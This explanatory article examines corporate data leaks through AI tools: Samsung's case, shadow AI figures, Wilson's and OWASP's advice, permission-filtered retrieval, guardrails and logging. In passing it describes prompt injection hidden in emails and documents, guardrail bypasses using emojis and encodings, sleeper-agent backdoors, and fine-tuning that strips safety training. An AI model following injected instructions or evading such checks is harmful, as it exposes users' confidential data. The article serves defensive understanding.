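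UpGuard cites 2026 figures from IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report* showing that shadow AI, meaning AI tools that staff use without the IT department's knowledge, was involved in 43% of security incidents, more than double the share a year earlier. These incidents cost an average of $5.39 million, and 49% led to data loss or compromise. IBM studies organisations that have already had a breach, so the 43% is a poor guide to companies in general. The incidents also include more than staff pasting data into AI tools. In one of UpGuard's examples, an employee at the software company Vercel gave an AI plugin sweeping access to company systems, which attackers later exploited.

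IBM and UpGuard also sell security products, so everyone who produced these figures, except perhaps whoever ran the survey, has a reason to want a large number. It seems safe to say that employees commonly put confidential data into AI tools. How often this harms anyone is much less clear, because most of these studies count what employees entered and don't track what happened to it.

### Bans or approved tools

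Jonathan Dambrot of Cranium, an AI security company, told IT Brew that shutting AI tools off is an "easier binary exercise" than building them into a business. If a ban works, the data never leaves the company, so the provider's terms don't matter. SK Hynix and Posco banned AI chatbots at about the same time as Samsung, and several large US banks banned or restricted them.

Wilson thinks blocking these tools no longer works. He told Alice that many security chiefs blocked generative AI entirely in 2023 and early 2024, but that by 2025 they were telling him they couldn't keep it out because their boards wanted it. He said of his own company's security chief that, unless people are allowed to use the tools, "he's just fighting shadow AI". Exabeam instead wrote an acceptable-use policy, approved particular tools and logged their use. Michael Rinehart of the data-security company Securiti similarly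 said in Dark Reading's 2023 article *Samsung Engineers Feed Sensitive Data to ChatGPT, Sparking Workplace AI Warnings* that people may get round a block if a tool is useful enough. Both men work for companies that benefit when customers monitor AI use instead of forbidding it.

The Samsung leak doesn't support them. The engineers weren't hiding anything, since their division had just allowed the tool, and the known leaks began after the ban ended, though earlier ones may have gone unnoticed. On that evidence, a ban was safer than permission with a warning. But as far as the reports show, Samsung's chip division hadn't done what Wilson recommends either, because in March 2023 it let employees use the public version of ChatGPT without negotiating terms for Samsung's data.

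An incident at CB Financial Services, a US bank, supports Wilson better. According to UpGuard, in May 2026 an employee preparing a presentation put customers' names, Social Security numbers and dates of birth into an unapproved AI tool. The bank reported it to the Securities and Exchange Commission as a material cybersecurity incident, the first such report to result from unauthorised AI use. An approved tool might have prevented this. Monitoring can help even where the rules fail. When the interim head of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, uploaded at least four restricted documents to public ChatGPT under a personal exception, the agency's sensors detected the uploads.

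Samsung has since accepted approved tools, though it took three years. It first steered staff to Gauss, its in-house AI platform. Nam (2026) reports in *Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations* that on 12 June 2026 Samsung let DX employees use ChatGPT, Gemini Enterprise and Claude. It kept Gauss, which connects to its internal systems. Before the change, Samsung tried out candidate services with about 2,500 employees, 이 (2026) reports in *삼성전자, 외부 생성형 AI 도입..."AX 본격화*. 이 describes the trial as a test of how useful the services were and doesn't mention security.

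The chip division had no date for joining when Nam wrote. Soon after, on 21 June, OpenAI announced ChatGPT Enterprise and its coding tool Codex for all Samsung Electronics staff in Korea, including those in the chip division, and for DX staff worldwide, in *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026). OpenAI lists data protection, access management and security controls among the product's features.

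The 2023 memo gave three reasons for worry: outside companies would store Samsung's data, Samsung would struggle to delete it, and other users might see it. Business terms mostly address the third, by ruling out training by default. Samsung's data still goes to another company's servers, and Samsung now seems to accept that in exchange for better tools. *Samsung's chip division is using Claude AI to speed up development* (Shaik, 2026) reports that by August 2026 Samsung's System LSI chip business was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, for semiconductor work. A coding tool has to read source code to be useful, so engineers in Samsung's chip business now routinely send an outside AI company the kind of material that caused the trouble in 2023.

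## What does Wilson advise, and how far does it work?

In his advice to developers, Wilson assumes that the model will sometimes fail. He said in his 2025 talk that prompt injection, invented answers and supply chain problems had all eased over two years but were no closer to a full solution. Most of the measures he recommends therefore limit how much information a failure can expose.

### The advice and the RAISE checklist

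For data leaks, the advice comes down to five measures:

1. Limit what the application is for. A fashion chatbot, in an example that Cyber Security Summary gives from the book, should offer only fashion advice. Wilson goes further than least privilege here, because he thinks there are jobs that developers shouldn't give a model at all, however narrow its permissions.
2. Limit what the model knows. Exabeam's assistant for security analysts receives a few kilobytes about one suspicious event, Wilson told AI or Not, and not the billions of log lines behind it.
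3. Control what the model can reach. The book reportedly recommends permissions based on a person's role, and database views, which show the model selected rows and columns instead of the whole database.
4. Check what enters and leaves the model, with guardrails on both sides.
5. Log every prompt and response, and watch the logs for unusual behaviour.

He also wants a human to approve risky actions, though he said in the talk that his opinions on this were evolving. People who use coding agents get tired of approving every small step and switch the approvals off. Attackers have also started to overwhelm human reviewers with requests.

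Wilson's book ends with a six-step checklist called Responsible AI Software Engineering (RAISE): limit your domain, balance your knowledge base, implement zero trust, manage your supply chain, build an AI red team, and monitor continuously. Praxen's *The RAISE Framework*, the documentation for an Exabeam tool that scores AI agents, uses these names. Cyber Security Summary lists the same six steps with slightly different wording. Wilson told the podcast *Redefining CyberSecurity* in 2024 that the checklist had "about 10 things", perhaps counting smaller items within the steps.

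Zero trust means checking every user, program and piece of data, even those already inside the system. It covers the third and fourth measures above. The two steps missing from the list above are vetting models, datasets and code from elsewhere, and having a red team, a group that attacks the company's own system to find its weaknesses.

Praxen gives zero trust 25% of an agent's score and each other step 15%, but these weights don't come from the book. For the second step, Praxen mainly checks whether an agent's sources are trustworthy, whereas the book's version reportedly also includes advice to supply no more data than the task requires. The book's version matters more for preventing leaks, because a salary spreadsheet can be trustworthy and still not belong in the context.

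### Between a confused deputy and a sleeper agent

Wilson tells developers to treat an LLM as something between a "confused deputy" and an "enemy sleeper agent". The first term comes from a 1988 article by the computer scientist Norm Hardy about a compiler, a program that translates code, which had permission to write to a protected folder. A user who lacked that permission asked the compiler to save its output under the name of the billing file in that folder, and the compiler overwrote the company's billing records. The compiler was a confused deputy because it had authority but could not tell that the user was misusing it. An LLM assistant that follows instructions hidden in an email is in the same position.

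A sleeper agent is hostile from the start but behaves well until it receives a signal. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison, Mu and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. The experiment shows that a developer could miss such a trigger, but not that any commercial model has one, because the researchers planted it themselves.

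Outsiders can trick a sound model, or the model may already be flawed when developers receive it. Developers usually can't rule out either risk, so Wilson concludes that they should assume all data going into the model is bad and all its output is tainted.

### What OWASP recommends

In 2023, OWASP's measures for this category dealt mainly with training. Developers were to scrub user data, limit outside sources, and screen inputs that might poison the model. The strictest rule barred training on material that some of the model's users are not allowed to see. Under this rule, a company that fine-tunes one assistant for all its staff can use only documents that every employee is allowed to read.

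OWASP replaced that rule in 2025 with a general instruction to apply least privilege. It also added user education, clear policies on keeping and deleting data, protection for the system prompt, and several privacy techniques from academic research. Cyber Security News reports three pieces of advice for the 2026 list as a whole: give agents as few capabilities as possible, check authorisation before retrieval, and validate both inputs and outputs.

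Wilson's advice overlaps with all three OWASP editions, but this is weak confirmation of his advice or OWASP's, since he led the project. He puts more weight than OWASP does on filtering the model's output and on logging. OWASP's preventive measures for disclosure in 2023 and 2025 included neither, even though in 2023 it had listed poor output filtering first among the causes.

### Why permissions have to come before retrieval

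Suppose a company connects 10,000 documents to an AI assistant for its staff. Priya, an employee, is allowed to read 200 of them. When she asks a question, the software puts the five documents that most closely match it in the model's context.

In the first design, the software searches all 10,000 documents, and the system prompt tells the model not to reveal anything Priya isn't allowed to see. The 200 documents she can see are only 2% of the collection, but people mostly ask about their own work, so assume that each retrieved document has a 50% chance of being one of them. The chance that she is allowed to see all five retrieved documents is then 0.5⁵, or about 3%. In the other 97% of searches, the model receives at least one document she isn't allowed to see.

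Now suppose the model leaks confidential information in only one of every 100 such searches. If staff ask 3,000 questions a day, it will leak something about 29 times a day (3,000 × 0.97 × 0.01). An employee trying to extract something can also keep rewording the question. After 100 attempts, the chance of at least one leak is 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), if the attempts are independent.

In the second design, the software looks up Priya's permissions and searches only her 200 documents. The other 9,800 can't enter the context, so no wording of the question will make the model repeat them. (This assumes that nobody trained the model on them.)

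Only the second design is an access control, a check that grants or refuses access according to who is asking. In the first, the model already has access, and the instruction only affects whether it repeats what it has read. The first design would be inadequate even with a much better model, because Priya's rights would still depend on how the model interprets the instruction.

A third design searches everything and then removes the forbidden documents before the model sees them. This is also an access control, but it can give poor answers. If Priya may read none of the top five results, the assistant has nothing to work with, even if a useful document that she may read came sixth. *How to prevent LLMs surfacing confidential employee or customer data*, by Arcjet, which sells security tools to developers, recommends filtering the search itself and checking the results again before they reach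 the model. NHIMG, which publishes guidance on the accounts that software uses, says that removing secrets from the finished answer is too late, because the system has already retrieved material the person had no right to.

Cyber Security News describes OWASP's 2026 advice as checking access "prior to embedding generation", wording that could mislead a developer. The software embeds the documents before anyone asks a question, so at that stage it can only record who may read each one. It still has to check Priya's access every time she searches.

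### What permission filtering misses

The filter works only if the permissions are right. If someone in human resources once shared the salary spreadsheet with the whole company, it's among Priya's 200 documents and the filter will let it through. Before the company had the assistant, she would have had to know the file existed or find it by chance, but now she only has to ask about pay. To address this problem, Microsoft added a setting called Restricted SharePoint Search, which limits company-wide search in Copilot to a list of up to 100 approved sites while a customer cleans up its permissions.

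Another gap is the summaries and other material that an assistant stores between conversations, which Arcjet warns about. If the assistant summarises a board paper for a director and saves the summary without the paper's restrictions, a later search may give it to Priya. The permissions in the index can also go out of date. If Priya changes teams on Monday and the index doesn't update them until Friday, she can search her old team's files for most of the week.

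The filter also doesn't stop prompt injection in a document that Priya is allowed to read, which is how the attacks on Microsoft Copilot and Slack AI worked. It does limit the loss, because an attacker who hijacks her assistant can reach 200 documents instead of 10,000. But those 200 may include all the confidential information she works with.

*Agentic AI and Security* (2025), an article on the software engineer Martin Fowler's website, calls the combination that made those attacks work the "lethal trifecta". It recommends splitting work into smaller tasks that each lack at least one of the three elements: sensitive data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. For Priya's assistant, outside communication is probably the easiest to remove. If the software refuses to load images from unknown websites or display links to them, a hijacked model loses the obvious ways to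 send her documents out. The developer can enforce this in ordinary code, so the protection doesn't depend on recognising the attack.

### Pattern filters and guardrails

The simplest filters look for patterns. A US Social Security number has groups of three, two and four digits, usually separated by hyphens, and a short rule called a regular expression can find that format in a model's answer. The rule will miss a number that the model spells out in words, and it may block a harmless order number in the same format. It can't detect a secret without a fixed format, such as a planned merger. Wilson said on *Redefining CyberSecurity* that developers can't rely on regular expressions to interpret what goes in and out of an LLM.

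More advanced guardrails use another model to judge the text. In his talk, Wilson showed a free one from Meta. It rated a prompt about the weather 0% risky and a prompt telling a user to reset their password at a strange website 97% risky. He then said the problem was not solved. Attackers hide instructions in foreign languages, compressed text, unusual character encodings and emojis.

Tests from 2025 support him. In *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, Hackett, Birch, Trawicki and colleagues (2025) tested six detection systems, including products from Microsoft and Meta, and in some tests got every attack through. One of their methods hid text inside emojis. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences. The attacks beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time,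 although most of the developers had originally reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Both studies tested whether attackers could get harmful prompts past a defence, so they are weaker evidence about filters that search a model's answers for private data.

Guardrails also take time. Wilson said that good detectors can be complex LLMs themselves, and that checking a prompt may take longer than answering it. He still recommends guardrails as one layer among several. In his 2025 interview with O'Reilly, he advised developers to put guardrails on inputs but assume they will fail, add guardrails on outputs to catch data that shouldn't leave, and keep unsafe data away from the model altogether. This last measure protects the most because it still works when both guardrails fail.

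### Three privacy techniques

OWASP's 2025 entry also recommends differential privacy, federated learning and homomorphic encryption. Each solves a narrower problem than developers might expect, and their overhead varies widely.

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect a trained model. The usual method caps each example's influence on the weights during training and adds random noise. In the formal definition, removing one record may change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, plus a tiny allowance called δ. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy.

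SC Media says that such methods may reduce accuracy "at the margins". The loss was much larger for VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model that Google trained this way from the beginning and released in September 2025. It answered about 11% of the general knowledge questions in the TriviaQA test correctly, compared with about 40% for Google's ordinary model of the same size. Google judged that private training produced models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. Google detected no memorisation in its tests of VaultGemma. The model's ε is at most 2, so one training sequence of 1,024 tokens can make any outcome at most about 7.4 times as likely (e² ≈ 7.4), apart from δ. This guarantee applies to each sequence separately, so a fact that appears in many sequences gets less protection.

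In federated learning, several devices or organisations train a shared model on their own data and send only updates to its weights. This needn't make the model worse. In *Photon* (2024), Sani, Iacob, Cao and colleagues trained models of up to seven billion parameters this way and found that they predicted text slightly better than centrally trained ones. The privacy benefit is less certain, because the updates can reveal the data behind them. In *DAGER* (2024), Petrov, Dimitrov, Baader and colleagues reconstructed the exact text of batches of up to 128 passages from the updates alone. The model can also memorise private text, just as it can in ordinary training.

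Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it, so a company could send a provider a question that the provider can't read. It is still very slow. In *THOR* (2024), Moon, Yoo, Jiang and colleagues ran an encrypted 128-token input through BERT-base, a language model from 2018, in about 10 minutes on one graphics processor. Without encryption, such a run takes a fraction of a second. BERT-base has around 110 million parameters, far fewer than the models in current chatbots.

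None of the three would have kept the salary spreadsheet from Priya. Differential privacy and federated learning apply to training, but the spreadsheet was in the model's context. Homomorphic encryption would hide it from the model's provider, but her own company's software would decrypt the answer and show it to her. A developer who uses an existing model and adds company documents through RAG should fix permissions long before considering any of the three.

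### Fine-tuning and self-hosting

Wilson has changed his mind about fine-tuning. According to Cyber Security Summary, his 2024 book recommends it for keeping a model on topic and reducing invented answers. Around the same time, he told AI or Not that a developer could fine-tune a model on legal textbooks to give it better intuition about the law. In his 2025 talk, he called fine-tuning "a bad idea" for anyone who doesn't work at a company like OpenAI or DeepMind. He said that it's very expensive, that studies show it wrecks a model's built-in safeguards, and that careful prompting and RAG can do almost anything developers want.

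The research on safeguards is fairly strong. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi, Zeng, Xie and colleagues (2023) removed much of the safety training from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with only 10 harmful examples, for less than $0.20. Ordinary, harmless training data also weakened the model's safeguards, though less. A small fine-tuning job can therefore be cheap, so the expense Wilson mentioned depends on the job.

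For private data, a better argument is that permission checks work on an index but not on a model's weights, though Wilson didn't make this argument in the talk. The legal textbooks he suggested in 2024 were safe in this respect because they contain no secrets. Using client files the same way would break OWASP's 2023 rule unless everyone who used the model was allowed to read every file.

He is also sceptical about self-hosting, in which a company runs a model on its own computers. He said in the talk that more people had begun asking about this in 2025, because they liked the Chinese model DeepSeek but didn't want to send their data to China. Wilson compared self-hosting DeepSeek to "inviting an enemy sleeper agent into your data center". In his view, these companies would avoid sending data abroad but bring in a lot of untrusted code that nobody can properly inspect.

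Wilson is right that self-hosting doesn't make a model trustworthy, but it is less risky than using DeepSeek's own service. Any hidden trigger would be in the weights wherever they run, and a customer of the service also sends DeepSeek its data. A self-hosted model can send data out only if other software gives it a network connection or a tool, and the company can withhold both. Some older model files can run hidden code when loaded, but newer formats such as safetensors store only the numbers. Self-hosting in a closed network is therefore a real improvement for a company whose main worry is a provider keeping its data. It doesn't stop one employee from seeing another's salary, and the company has to secure the servers itself.

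### Logging everything

Wilson's last measure, logging "everything that goes in and out of that LLM", conflicts with his second, giving the model as little data as possible. The log would include the documents retrieved for each question. Even if the permission filter works perfectly, 3,000 questions a day that each retrieve five documents would add 15,000 copies of company documents to the log every day, and security staff who may have no right to read the originals could open them. The log would also store any password an employee pastes in by mistake.

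Such logs sometimes leak. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet, with more than a million log entries that included users' chats and secret keys. Logging everything by default is also hard to reconcile with European data protection law, which requires organisations to limit personal data to what their purpose needs and to keep it no longer than necessary.

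Logs are still worth keeping because guardrails fail, and a company then needs some way to discover that an attack got through and what it exposed. But Wilson has a commercial interest in this advice. His company, Exabeam, sells software that analyses security logs for unusual behaviour by people and, more recently, by AI agents. When Exabeam (2026) released Praxen, which checks agents before they go into use, it presented the tool as the first stage of a strategy that also includes its monitoring of agents in operation. In the talk, Wilson mentioned his company's monitoring right after advising the audience to log everything and analyse the results.

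Wilson doesn't address the conflict with data minimisation in the talk. His Dataversity article about employees' use of AI tools, *Data Governance in the AI Era*, contains part of an answer. He recommends company logins and audit trails that show who used which tool and when. Such a record needn't contain what anyone typed. He also tells companies to sort their data by sensitivity.

Developers could apply the same rules to their own logs. For Priya's question, the log could store her name, the time, the identifiers of the five documents and any action the assistant took, but not the documents' text. That would be enough to work out later which files an attack had reached. It would be less useful for discovering the attack, since the malicious instructions are in the text. To catch these instructions, a developer could keep the full prompts and responses in a separate log for a few days, remove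 passwords and personal details where filters can find them, and let only a few investigators read that log.
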